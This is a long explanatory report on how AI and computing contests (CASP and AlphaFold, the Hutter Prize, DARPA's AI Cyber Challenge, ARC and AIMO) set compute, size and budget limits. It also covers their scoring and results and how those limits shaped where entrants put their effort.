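Biologists quickly adopted AlphaFold. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) applied it to nearly all human proteins. Their paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, reports that decades of experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers over 260 million predictions for free, and researchers have used them in work on a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

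DeepMind did a little of the engineering specifically for the contest. The team later dropped repeated passes that had multiplied the computing by eight for hardly any gain in accuracy, which made sense only when ranking mattered more than speed. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* notes that DeepMind also entered as a human group, not a server. The 2021 paper presents a prediction made after CASP "without intervention" for one protein of 2,180 amino acids, which suggests that people had intervened during the contest.

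AlphaFold 2's known failures have more to do with biology than with the test. Its accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. It is also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins, and a single predicted structure poorly describes a protein that switches between several. AlphaFold 2 did not fail on ordinary new proteins, as an entry that had only learned the habits of CASP's organisers would have.

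### What DeepMind published, and when

CASP required DeepMind to submit only an abstract. The full paper and code came out in July 2021, eight months after the contest. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a post on the Oxford research group blog Blopig, welcomed the release because it included everything needed to run the system on any protein, with "no small print this time". The first batch of free predictions followed a week later.

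AlphaFold 3 was less open. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the method to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 with a description of the algorithm but no code. Outsiders could use a website that limited the number of predictions per day and the choice of molecules.

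More than a thousand scientists signed an open letter objecting that nobody could properly check or build on AlphaFold 3, and that *Nature* had waived its own rules on code. DeepMind promised to release the program within six months and did so in November, but gave the weights only to academics who applied, for non-commercial use. Many of the paper's authors worked at Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that DeepMind had launched, so AlphaFold 3 had commercial value that AlphaFold 2 had lacked in 2021.

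CASP's rules could not have prevented this. Its 2024 round ran that summer, when entrants had access to the AlphaFold 3 website but not the program. Investors have since put large sums into closed models. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company secured its second multibillion-dollar investment in six months. Isomorphic had announced that February that its proprietary successor to AlphaFold 3 was more than twice as accurate on a difficult test with drug-like molecules. Open alternatives include ESMFold2, which produced a much larger free atlas of structures, according to *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026).

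### After single chains

CASP had no threshold, but DeepMind seems to have acted as if it had passed one. The company did not enter in 2022, and by August 2026 it had dissolved the AlphaFold team, moving some members to other projects or to Isomorphic Labs. Many of them had moved more than a year earlier. Moult was not surprised, and told Randolph that from DeepMind's perspective, "they did it. What's the next mission?"

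Other groups carried on, and CASP gave them new problems by adding kinds of molecules while keeping its procedure. The ARC Prize foundation, by contrast, replaces a beaten test with a new one. CASP15, in 2022, ran pilot categories for RNA, small molecules bound to proteins, and molecules that take several shapes. The big advance that year was in predicting protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, after groups adapted AlphaFold to them.

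CASP scores predictions of the surfaces where protein chains meet using F1, the harmonic mean of the fraction of real contacts that a model predicts and the fraction of its predicted contacts that are real. If two chains touch at 50 places and a model predicts 40 contacts, of which 36 are right, the fractions are 0.72 and 0.90, and the score is 2 × 0.72 × 0.90 ÷ (0.72 + 0.90), or 0.80. In 2024, the best models for each complex averaged about 0.80.

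That round, CASP16, drew 110 groups from 22 countries and over 128,000 submissions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found almost no further improvement for single proteins, and argue that the models already agree with the experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. The remaining poor models were mostly of proteins longer than 500 amino acids. Elsewhere there was plenty of room for improvement:

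- The leading groups predicted slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.
- Almost all RNA models were poor unless the group could copy from a related structure.
- Of ten molecules with several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one yielded an accurate structure for a shape that nobody had seen before.
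- When groups ranked small molecules by how tightly they bind to a protein, the best put roughly 71% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Giving them the true structures did not help.

Predictions of the positions of small molecules were better, though how good they were depends on the error allowed. Specialists usually count an error of up to 2.5 Å as success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that chemists choosing the next compound to make would accept that, and suggest 1 Å. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran as a comparison, had a median error of just over 1 Å, so it met the usual standard for most molecules and the stricter one for about half. It comfortably beat every group that entered.

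Most groups had built their entries on some version of AlphaFold, so they competed partly on how well they used it. With no compute cap, many generated a large number of models and tried to pick the best. One group, MassiveFold, made about 8,040 models for each of many targets. AlphaFold 2 needs 1.1 minutes per model for a protein of 384 amino acids. At that rate, 8,040 models of a single protein take 147 GPU-hours, three times what the ARC Prize allowed for 240 puzzles.

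The organisers responded by sharing the computing instead of capping it, giving every group MassiveFold's models in an extra stage. This helped some weaker groups but generally did not make the results more accurate. The difficulty was choosing among candidates, as it was in the AIMO rounds. Two teams produced the best models of complexes but ranked them less well, and their lead shrank when the assessors counted only each group's first choice.

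Antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard to predict. The two proteins have not evolved together, so there are no matching mutations to show where they touch. The most successful group combined AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method that tries different ways of fitting the two shapes together, but the group still scored poorly on three of eight complexes.

### The funding gap and CASP17

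CASP costs little to run because laboratories donate the test proteins and entrants pay for their own work. *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) record of its main US government grant, lists $638,990 for the 2024 financial year, less than the ARC Prize's purse in any year. The grant period ended on 31 May 2025. With no renewal in place that summer, CASP nearly shut down, less than a year after the Nobel Prize for a system that had become well known through the competition. CASP survived, and its website still names the same part of NIH as its sponsor.

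The organisers designed CASP17, the 2026 round, around the prediction failures of 2024. They said they wanted to bring about breakthroughs where deep learning had not yet succeeded. They made antibodies and other immune complexes a separate category, and for ordinary proteins they asked for difficult cases, such as very large ones and those with few known relatives. They also initially withheld the number of copies of each chain in a complex, which biologists often don't know either.

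Groups shifted their effort towards the new targets. In an interim count from CASP, 186 groups had taken part, 103 of them in the RNA category and 99 in single proteins. RNA accounted for 9,743 of the 25,945 submissions, and single proteins for 3,371. The organisers decide how many targets of each kind to release, so the submission counts partly reflect their choices, but entering the RNA category was voluntary and carried no prize money.

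The results came out at the end of November, when entrants met in Rome. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report from China's Xinhua news agency, write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel on one of the Tianhe supercomputers and then selects from the models they produce. CASP ranks groups against one another, so a first place in immune complexes could still mean a low score.

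## The Hutter Prize: counting the program's own size

The Hutter Prize rewards people for compressing a single file, enwik9, which contains the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as it stood on 3 March 2006. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, launched the prize in 2006 and pays the awards himself. Each entry must include a program that can restore every character of the file, and the organisers add the program's size to that of the compressed text. Anyone can download enwik9 and study it for years, whereas CASP and the ARC Prize depend on secret test material.

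Hutter argues that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently, because both depend on finding regularities. The contest began with a smaller extract, the 100-megabyte enwik8, and a €50,000 fund. In February 2020 Hutter made the file, the fund and the limits on time, memory and disk space ten times larger. His co-organiser Bowery (2020) estimated in *Hutter Prize Goes Big* that the new file holds about as much text as a person can read in a lifetime.

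### Why better prediction makes a smaller file

An uncompressed file uses 8 bits for each byte, which in English text is usually one character. A compressor can use fewer bits for characters it expects. If it gave the next character a probability p, the ideal cost of recording that character is

code length = −log₂(p) bits

Suppose the text so far is "Paris is the capital of Fr" and the next letter is "a". A program with no information about the text gives each of the 256 possible bytes the same probability, so encoding the letter takes −log₂(1/256), or 8 bits. A program that has learned which letters follow "Fr" might give "a" a probability of 1/4, which takes 2 bits. One that has learned some geography might give it 98%, which takes 0.03 bits. If a program confidently predicts a different letter and gives "a" a probability of only 1/1,024, it needs 10 bits.

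Arithmetic coding gets very close to these ideal lengths. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next characters in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the actual character, divides that slice in the same way for the next character, and so on. Three characters with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave a slice 1/64 wide. Specifying a number inside that slice takes about six binary digits, the sum of the characters' ideal lengths of 1, 2 and 3. To recover the text, the decompressor makes the same predictions, cuts the same slices and checks which one contains the number at each step, so it needs a complete copy of the predictor.

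Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that language models learn by minimising the same sum of code lengths. Any language model can therefore serve as a compressor.

### The rules and one payout

Under the current Hutter Prize rules, an entrant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive, a program that recreates the file when run. The score is the size of the compressor plus the size of the archive. Neither program may use a network connection, an outside dictionary or a GPU, and each may use at most 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk space. The time limit is 70,000 ÷ T hours, where T is the computer's score on a standard speed test. The organisers' test laptop scores about 1,427 on one core, which allows 49 hours.

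The award depends on the previous record L and the new total S:

award = €500,000 × (L − S) ÷ L

In February 2024 Kaido Orav reduced the record by 1.382%, from 114,156,155 bytes to 112,578,322. The same percentage of the €500,000 fund is €6,911. The minimum award is €5,000, so an entry has to improve the record by at least 1%. The fund does not shrink after an award, but the next entrant has to beat the new record. Before receiving any money, winners must publish documented source code under an open-source licence and explain their ideas. The public has at least 30 days to comment.

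Entrants may tune their programs to enwik9 as much as they like, and the programs may fail on every other file. Storing the text in the decompressor gains nothing, because the decompressor's size counts toward the total. The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, gives the extreme case of a decompressor that contains all of enwik9 and needs no compressed text. It would be a gigabyte in size, so it would have compressed nothing. Hutter also counts the compressor's size to discourage large hand-made word tables, since a table then adds two or three times its own size to the total.

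### Twenty years of winners

The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists eight awards. As of June 2026, the most recent was from September 2024.

| Date | Winner | File | Total size | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 17.07 MB | €3,416 |
| May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 16.48 MB | €1,732 |
| May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 15.95 MB | €1,614 |
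| November 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 15.28 MB | €2,085 |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | enwik9 | 115.35 MB | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | enwik9 | 114.16 MB | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | enwik9 | 112.58 MB | €6,911 |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | enwik9 | 110.79 MB | €7,950 |

The awards add up to €37,895. (The page's total of €29,945 leaves out the last one.) The record works out to 0.886 bits per byte, as if the program gave the correct next byte a probability of 54.1% every time. A further 1% improvement would raise that probability only to 54.4%.

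All the winners entered alone, except for one pair. Rhatushnyak won every award for the smaller file, and he did not have to publish his source code, which Hutter says made him difficult to beat. After the 2020 rules required publication, four people won within about three years, building on earlier open programs. The tenfold increase in the fund may also have helped, though nobody beat the starting record for almost a year. From January 2021 Hutter eased the target by 5,000 bytes a day. Margaritov did not need this allowance to win, but it raised his award above the €5,660 that the formula gives.

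The winning programs mostly use context mixing, in which many small predictors each predict what comes next, for example from the last few letters or from what followed the same phrase the last time it appeared. The program combines these predictions and gives more weight to the predictors that have been accurate so far.

The prize pays for each improvement and has no threshold at which an entrant might stop. Hutter prefers this to an all-or-nothing target that perhaps nobody reaches. Nobody reached the ARC Prize's target in 2024, so its $600,000 went unclaimed. Hutter calculates that his prize's awards will total €500,000 only if small steps eventually bring the file down to 43 MB.

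### Counting a language model's weights

Delétang and colleagues, who included Hutter, used existing language models to compress enwik9. They calculated each result with and without the size of the model's weights, counting two bytes per weight.

| Compressor | Size without weights | Size with weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a common compression program | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Small model, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
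| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla reduced the text to about 83 MB, 25% less than the prize record and close to the 75 MB that Hutter thinks a person might achieve. But its weights take up 140 gigabytes. It saves about 28 MB per gigabyte of text compared with the record-holding program, so it would have to compress about five terabytes of similar text before the savings exceeded the size of the weights. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so the model may have memorised parts of the file. However, the researchers fed the models only 2,048 bytes at a time, which probably made the results worse.

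A run-time budget does not account for knowledge acquired in training. At two bytes each, the four billion weights in NVARC's winning ARC entry would take up eight times as much space as enwik9. Counting the program's size penalizes everything that training adds to an entry, including the prior knowledge that Chollet wanted a measure of intelligence to discount.

Counting the program's size does not limit what entrants spend on development. Someone could test a million designs on a supercomputer and submit the best one without penalty, as long as its program is small. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest also limits the size of what entrants submit, but with a fixed cap. According to *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, an entry's code and compressed model together may take up at most 16 million bytes.

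### Training during compression

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern.net, objects that counting the program's size excludes the large models behind recent progress in AI. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size.

Hutter replies that a large network can compete if it learns while it compresses. The compressor and the decompressor start with identical untrained networks, which a few lines of code can generate. The compressor predicts the next piece of text, encodes it, and then trains on it. The decompressor makes the same prediction, decodes the piece, and trains on it in the same way. The two networks stay identical, so the archive need not contain trained weights. Early predictions are poor because the network has read almost nothing, but Hutter considers this an acceptable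 drawback for a test that nobody can pass by memorising the answers beforehand.

Fabrice Bellard's compressor nncp applies the method to a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. His paper *nncp v2.1* describes it as the first practical Transformer to beat the best text compressors on enwik9. Version 3 has 199 million weights, which would take up about 400 MB at two bytes each, but its decompressor is only 0.2 MB.

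The decompressor has to repeat all the training, which takes too long for the prize. Bellard's results therefore appear in the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which Matt Mahoney, another organiser of the prize, has run since 2006. The benchmark uses the same file and counts the decompressor's size, but it offers no money. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) sets no limit on time, memory or disk space.

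The first three rows below come from Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, as of March 2026. The prize winner's size is slightly smaller here than in the prize's own list because Mahoney does not count the compressor.

| Program | Total size | Hardware | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|
| fx2-cmix, the 2024 prize winner | 110.35 MB | One processor core | Within the prize's limit |
| cmix v21 | 108.24 MB | Desktop processor, 31 GB of memory | 173 hours |
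| nncp v3.2 | 107.26 MB | One RTX 3090 GPU | 67 hours |
| tufazip | 105.39 MB | Two B200 GPUs | About a week |

The last entry comes from Tufa Labs, the company that won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest. According to He (2026), in *tufazip*, the entry ranked second when he submitted it in September. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) reports that a dozen hybrid compressors could beat it by late November, though none relied on a neural network alone.

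He did use some earlier training, since his network starts from a smaller trained model of 34 million weights, compressed to 4.33 MB, or about one bit per weight. The benchmark counts those bytes once, so the starting weights had to save more than 4.33 MB to be worth including. The Hutter Prize would count them in both the compressor and the archive, for a total of at least 109.71 MB. That total beats the record but just misses the required 1% improvement, even before considering the GPUs.

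On Mahoney's measure, tufazip's result is 4.5% smaller than the prize winner's. The gap is nearly as large as the prize record's improvement between 2019 and 2024, but it is modest given that two B200s can perform tens of thousands of times as many operations per second as one laptop core. Chinchilla's result was 25% below the record, but its hardware was not limited and the size of its weights was not counted. Most of that difference therefore seems to come from information stored in Chinchilla's weights during training, not from extra computing during compression.

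### Hutter's case for the hardware limits

Hutter wants people with ordinary computers to be able to compete. One of the most successful early entrants had to travel seven or eight kilometres by bicycle to use a machine with just 512 megabytes of memory. Hutter also calculates that if 5,000 potential entrants each spent €100 on more memory, the total would equal the prize fund. Long runs also burden entrants, because developing a compressor takes many trials.

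Hutter also wants to reward ideas rather than spending. With unlimited computing power, one could in theory approach the best possible compression by trying every program. He excludes GPUs because they favour methods that do the same operation on many numbers at once over other kinds of algorithm. He argues that a good new algorithm should show its advantage in 100 hours as clearly as in 10,000.

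That last argument is doubtful for neural networks, which often show their advantage only after a lot of training. Hutter's reply about learning during compression answers the objection to counting weights, but not the objection to the time limit. He acknowledges that large Transformers achieve the best results this way but are too slow for the contest.

The Gwern.net essay also argues that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, apart from supplying two convenient test files. This seems broadly right, although the prize has influenced other compressors. Margaritov's 2021 entry reordered the Wikipedia articles, and Knoll later used that idea in the unrestricted version of cmix.

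The essay proposes a replacement in which models predict future edits to Wikipedia, using a fixed amount of computing for the run. Each entrant would receive the current champion's predictions and earn credit only for improving on them. Nobody could memorise edits that do not exist yet, so the organisers would no longer need to count the program's size. But like CASP, the contest would not limit what entrants spend on training.

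## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: fixed budgets and required publication

Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) built systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA ran the contest from August 2023 to August 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Entries could call commercial models over the internet during the test, which ARC Prize entries cannot do. Every team had the same budget for these models.

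### Where the $29.5 million went

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) divided the purse among three stages. Up to seven small companies could win $1 million each for a paper of up to 20 pages describing the system they planned to build. DARPA scheduled these payments for March 2024, five months before any system faced a scored test, so they were closer to development grants than to ordinary prizes. The top seven teams in the semifinal won $2 million each. The remaining $8.5 million, less than a third of the purse, depended on the final, with $4 million for first place, $3 million for second and $1.5 million for third.

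The semifinal, held in August 2024 at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, reduced 42 teams to seven. Each finalist then had $100,000 of cloud computing for development. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist another $50,000 in model credits. The total of $250,000 a team was nearly twice what a system could spend in the scored final.

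In return, finalists had to release their semifinal and final systems under an open-source licence within two weeks of the final. The rule covered any model a team made for the contest, but exempted commercial products and anything the team owned before the contest began.

### Two budgets for one run

After three unscored practice rounds, the scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. Teams lost access to their systems when it began. The systems received 53 challenges based on real C and Java programs, and 48 of these challenges counted towards the score. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in them, but systems also earned points for real, previously unknown flaws. The most detailed account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which was written partly by members of the winning team and of the company that organised the contest.

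Each system could spend $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on model calls. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), submissions made after a system exceeded either budget did not count. The organisers charged model calls at the providers' public prices, so, unlike the ARC Prize organisers with o3-preview, they never had to guess a price. Systems could use only approved model services and had little other internet access.

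A team could also use its own model if the model ran on the Azure machines. Unlike teams that called Claude or GPT, it had to get approval a week before the round, publish the weights, and give the organisers everything they needed to retrain the model.

DARPA also barred teams from training a model to act as a lookup table from known programs to their flaws, and from comparing the test code with the public original to see what the organisers had changed. Either method might have won points without helping anyone secure real software.

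### Scoring speed and accuracy

Systems earned up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed, up to 6 for repairing one, and up to 1 for correctly judging somebody else's bug report. They earned up to 7 more for correctly linking a proof, a repair and a report about the same flaw, and lost points for a wrong link. The points for proofs, repairs and judgements fell steadily to half their initial value at the deadline.

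For each challenge, the organisers multiplied the total by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. Suppose a system proves a flaw a quarter of the way through the time allowed and repairs it at the halfway point. The proof earns 1.75 points and the repair 4.5. Linking the two adds half their sum, for a total of 9.375. If the system also makes three bad submissions, r is one half and the score falls only to 8.8. With nine bad submissions, r is one quarter and the score is 6.4.

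A patch had to keep the program working and block every input that any team or the organisers used to demonstrate the flaw. A patch that blocked only the input a team's own system had found could therefore fail if a rival had found another that triggered the same flaw.

### The results of August 2025

DARPA reported that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. The semifinal figures were 37% and 25%. Better systems probably explain much of the improvement, but the conditions also changed. In the semifinal, a system could repair only flaws it had itself proved, and it worked in a much more restricted environment.

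DARPA also counted 18 real flaws and 11 repairs for them. CyberScoop reported that all 11 repairs were in Java programs and none in C. Later counts of real flaws are higher, presumably because checking continued after the announcement. Zhang and colleagues list 25, of which the systems repaired 12. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, says an outside firm confirmed 27 issues.

| Team | Score | Cloud spending | Model spending | Share of total budget |
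|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $73,900 | $29,400 | 77% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $18,500 | $21,100 | 29% |
| Theori | 210.7 | $20,300 | $11,500 | 24% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $63,200 | $12,200 | 56% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $54,900 | $2,900 | 43% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $38,700 | $1,100 | 29% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,100 | $600 | 6% |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won by a wide margin. Theori would have taken second place from Trail of Bits without its accuracy penalty for bad submissions, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

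No team used up either budget. Together they spent about 38% of the $945,000 available, and less than a quarter of the money for models. Technical failures caused some of the underspending. Lacrosse's system crashed early, and the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring around the middle of the round, probably because one very large program filled their disks. Zhang and colleagues observe that teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, but this is weak evidence that spending raised scores, because a crashed system stops both spending and scoring.

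DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. The results slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* define a task as one successful proof, repair, judgement or link, and give total spending as $359,000. These figures imply about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right or wrong, after removing duplicates. DARPA's count may include duplicates, since Lacrosse's system alone submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

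A finished repair costs much more than $152. Dividing each team's total cost by its number of correct repairs gives about $3,300 for Team Atlanta and $1,600 for Theori, which may still be cheap compared with paying specialists.

### Did the budget shape the systems?

*PatchIsland* (2026), the paper on Team Atlanta's repair software, lists limited computing and model budgets among the contest's constraints. All seven teams wrote software to track and cap their spending on models, and Shellphish said a wrongly set model budget was one of the faults that hurt its system. Lacrosse's system tried cheaper models before expensive ones. Trail of Bits welcomed the final's larger budgets in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) because they allowed more thorough testing of repairs and a wider choice of models.

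These effects are modest, and the leftover money suggests that the size of the budget seldom constrained a system. Zhang and colleagues write that the organisers set the budget high enough not to limit what teams could try.

Access to commercial models probably mattered more. About 94% of model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Two teams trained open models for the contest, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final, a small version of Meta's Llama that it had adapted for analysing C code. Zhang and colleagues explain that training was costly and uncertain, while writing better prompts for a leading commercial model was more predictable. The openness rule also favoured commercial models, because teams had to publish any model they trained themselves but not the commercial models they used. In the ARC and AIMO contests, where commercial models are unavailable, the winners spent much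 of their effort on training.

AIxCC teams concentrated on the software around the models. Team Atlanta combined several independent ways of finding flaws with eight repair agents. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models and broke the work into small steps that mid-priced models could handle. Team Fuzzing Brain had AI write over 90% of its code.

The scoring rules also influenced strategy. Team Atlanta could have submitted repairs for flaws it had not proved, but chose not to after long debate and internal tests. Theori accepted the risk and got three such repairs right. Team Atlanta calculated that 44% of Theori's submissions were accurate, compared with 91% of its own. The formula turns those shares into multipliers of about 0.90 and 0.9999, a fairly small difference given the gap in accuracy.

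Reliability mattered most. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary automated testing, with no language model, and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Two simple AI repair agents, given the organisers' proofs, together produced correct repairs for 36. They estimate that a system that had done just this without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

### The published systems in 2026

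Four teams released their code on the day of the results, and the others followed. But more than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that built them. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and a contest cloud that DARPA had since shut down. The budget probably contributed, since teams with $85,000 of computing had little reason to make a system that would run on one machine.

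Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Atlantis, moved its three main flaw-finding parts to a common framework, which took between one and about four days for each part. They then ran the resulting system on eight open-source projects, using one computer and at most 24 hours and $50 of model calls per project. It found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious. By the time of the paper, maintainers had fixed three and confirmed another. The number of flaws found can't be compared with results from the final, which used different programs, but the system was clearly useful with at most $400 of model calls in all, less than 1% of each team's model budget in the final. Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that OpenSSF took on the framework in April 2026.

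DARPA and ARPA-H had set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. The government paid out $830,000, or $10,000 a flaw. On its own site, FuzzingBrain, the Fuzzing Brain team lists 62 discoveries since the contest and says the projects have repaired 36 of them. Some of the 62 may be among the 83.

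The systems had to be changed for this work so that they could write reports for people instead of scoring software and accept a wider range of programs. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system to examine medical devices. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the technology. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, although it now sells its system as Xint.

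### Commercial models outside the contest

General-purpose AI tools have become serious competitors. Zhang and colleagues tested two repair agents, one of which was an August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Code correctly repaired 33 of the 63 planted flaws for about $120 in model calls, while Team Atlanta correctly repaired 31 in the contest. The test was much easier than the contest, because Claude Code received a proof of each flaw and could make several attempts, and experts picked out the correct repairs afterwards.

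Those experts rejected 38% of the Claude Code repairs that had passed every automatic check. In the contest, about 16% of Team Atlanta's repair submissions and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. The extra checks the teams built into their systems probably account for much of the difference.

Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues call its performance striking and expect stronger models to allow simpler systems. OpenAI followed in November with GPT-6 Cyber. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) describes it as a model for finding and patching flaws, with stricter protection against misuse.

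The finalists argue that their tools do similar work for far less. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude without realising it and get reports of little value. He has an interest in saying so, and the contest systems also depend on commercial models. The ported version of Atlantis, for example, calls Claude and GPT-4o. Its main advantages are that its operators can fix the spending in advance and that ordinary testing software does part of the work.

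Checking a flaw report also takes time. The maintainers of curl, one of the programs used in the final, closed their reward scheme for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed the people checking them. Chin and colleagues cite this as a reason to value systems that prove a flaw exists and test a repair before reporting it. The contest's scoring rewarded such systems.

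## What the limits held down and where effort went

Most of the contests limited what a finished system could use on the test problems, but none capped spending before the test. The table compares the best result within each contest's limits with a result outside them, on the same or similar problems.

| Contest | Limited | Left free | Inside the limits | Outside the limits | Delay | What followed |
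|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | 12 hours on one old processor, no internet | Training, data, staff | 55.5%, November 2024 | 87.5%, December 2024 | No entry caught up before the contest moved on | A harder test with the same target |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025–2026 | 12 hours on four processors, no internet | Training, data, staff | 91.25%, December 2026 | 84.6%, February 2026 | About ten months | Last contest on this test |
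| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Kaggle limits, actions in the game | Training, harness, reasoning between moves | 72.56%, December 2026 | 99.9%, September 2026 | Gap still open | ARC-AGI-4 planned for early 2027 |
| AIMO, second round, 2025 | 5 hours on four processors, no internet | Training, data, staff | 34 of 50 | 50 of 50, March 2025 | Unknown for the same problems | Harder problems, better processor |
| AIMO main award | Approved contests, public models | Computing | No award | Gold standard, July 2025 | Unclaimed over a year later | A contest for fully open models |
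| CASP14, 2020 | Days or weeks per protein | Computing, data, staff | Median GDT_TS of 92.4 | No separate result | None | DeepMind left, CASP added harder targets |
| Hutter Prize | Program size, about 50 hours on one core | Development | 110.35 MB, 2024 | 105.39 MB, 2026 | Gap still open | No end point |
| AIxCC final, 2025 | $85,000 of cloud computing, $50,000 of model calls | Development | 43 of 63 flaws repaired by seven systems | 33 of 63 by Claude Code, on an easier test | None | Published code, awards for real use |

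Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost Vahdati and colleagues list as $13.62 a task. This was the best commercial result in February, overtaking the 72.9% that had led at the start of the month. Chen's winning score was 18 points above the earlier result but less than seven above Gemini's. If Chen's system used its whole budget of about $0.20 a task, Gemini cost about 68 times as much to run.

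The ban on internet access seems to have mattered more than the limit on computing hours in the ARC and AIMO contests, because entrants had to wait for free models as good as the commercial ones or train their own. Computing was probably not the tightest limit, since the best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24% to 91% under an unchanged budget, and the AIxCC finalists left most of theirs unspent.

### What a $700,000 prize is worth to an entrant

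Economists often model a contest as a lottery in which every dollar of effort buys a ticket, an idea they credit to Gordon Tullock. An entrant's chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending. If it spends x and all the entrants together spend X, its expected profit from a prize V is

V × x/X − x

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X². It should therefore keep spending until V(X − x)/X² falls to 1. If there are n identical entrants, X equals nx, and each of them spends

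x = V(n − 1)/n²

Together, n teams competing for a prize V spend V(n − 1)/n, which is always less than the prize. With a prize of $700,000 and the 1,455 teams of the 2025 ARC contest, each team would spend about $481, and together they would spend about $699,500.

Even $481 is too high, because an award for reaching 85% is worth its full amount only if someone is certain to reach it. If the teams put the chance at one in ten, the figure falls to $48. *ARC Prize 2025* lists the five awards for top scores that year, which totaled $50,000. A single prize of that size would justify $34 a team.

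Kaggle's free computing was worth more than that. A full run cost about $48 and teams made about ten entries each, so an average team could use roughly $500 of machine time.

The model may be about right for people who tried a few ideas in their spare time, but it is badly wrong for serious entrants. The two people behind the Trelis entry put in about three months of work, which would cost far more than $481 at any ordinary wage.

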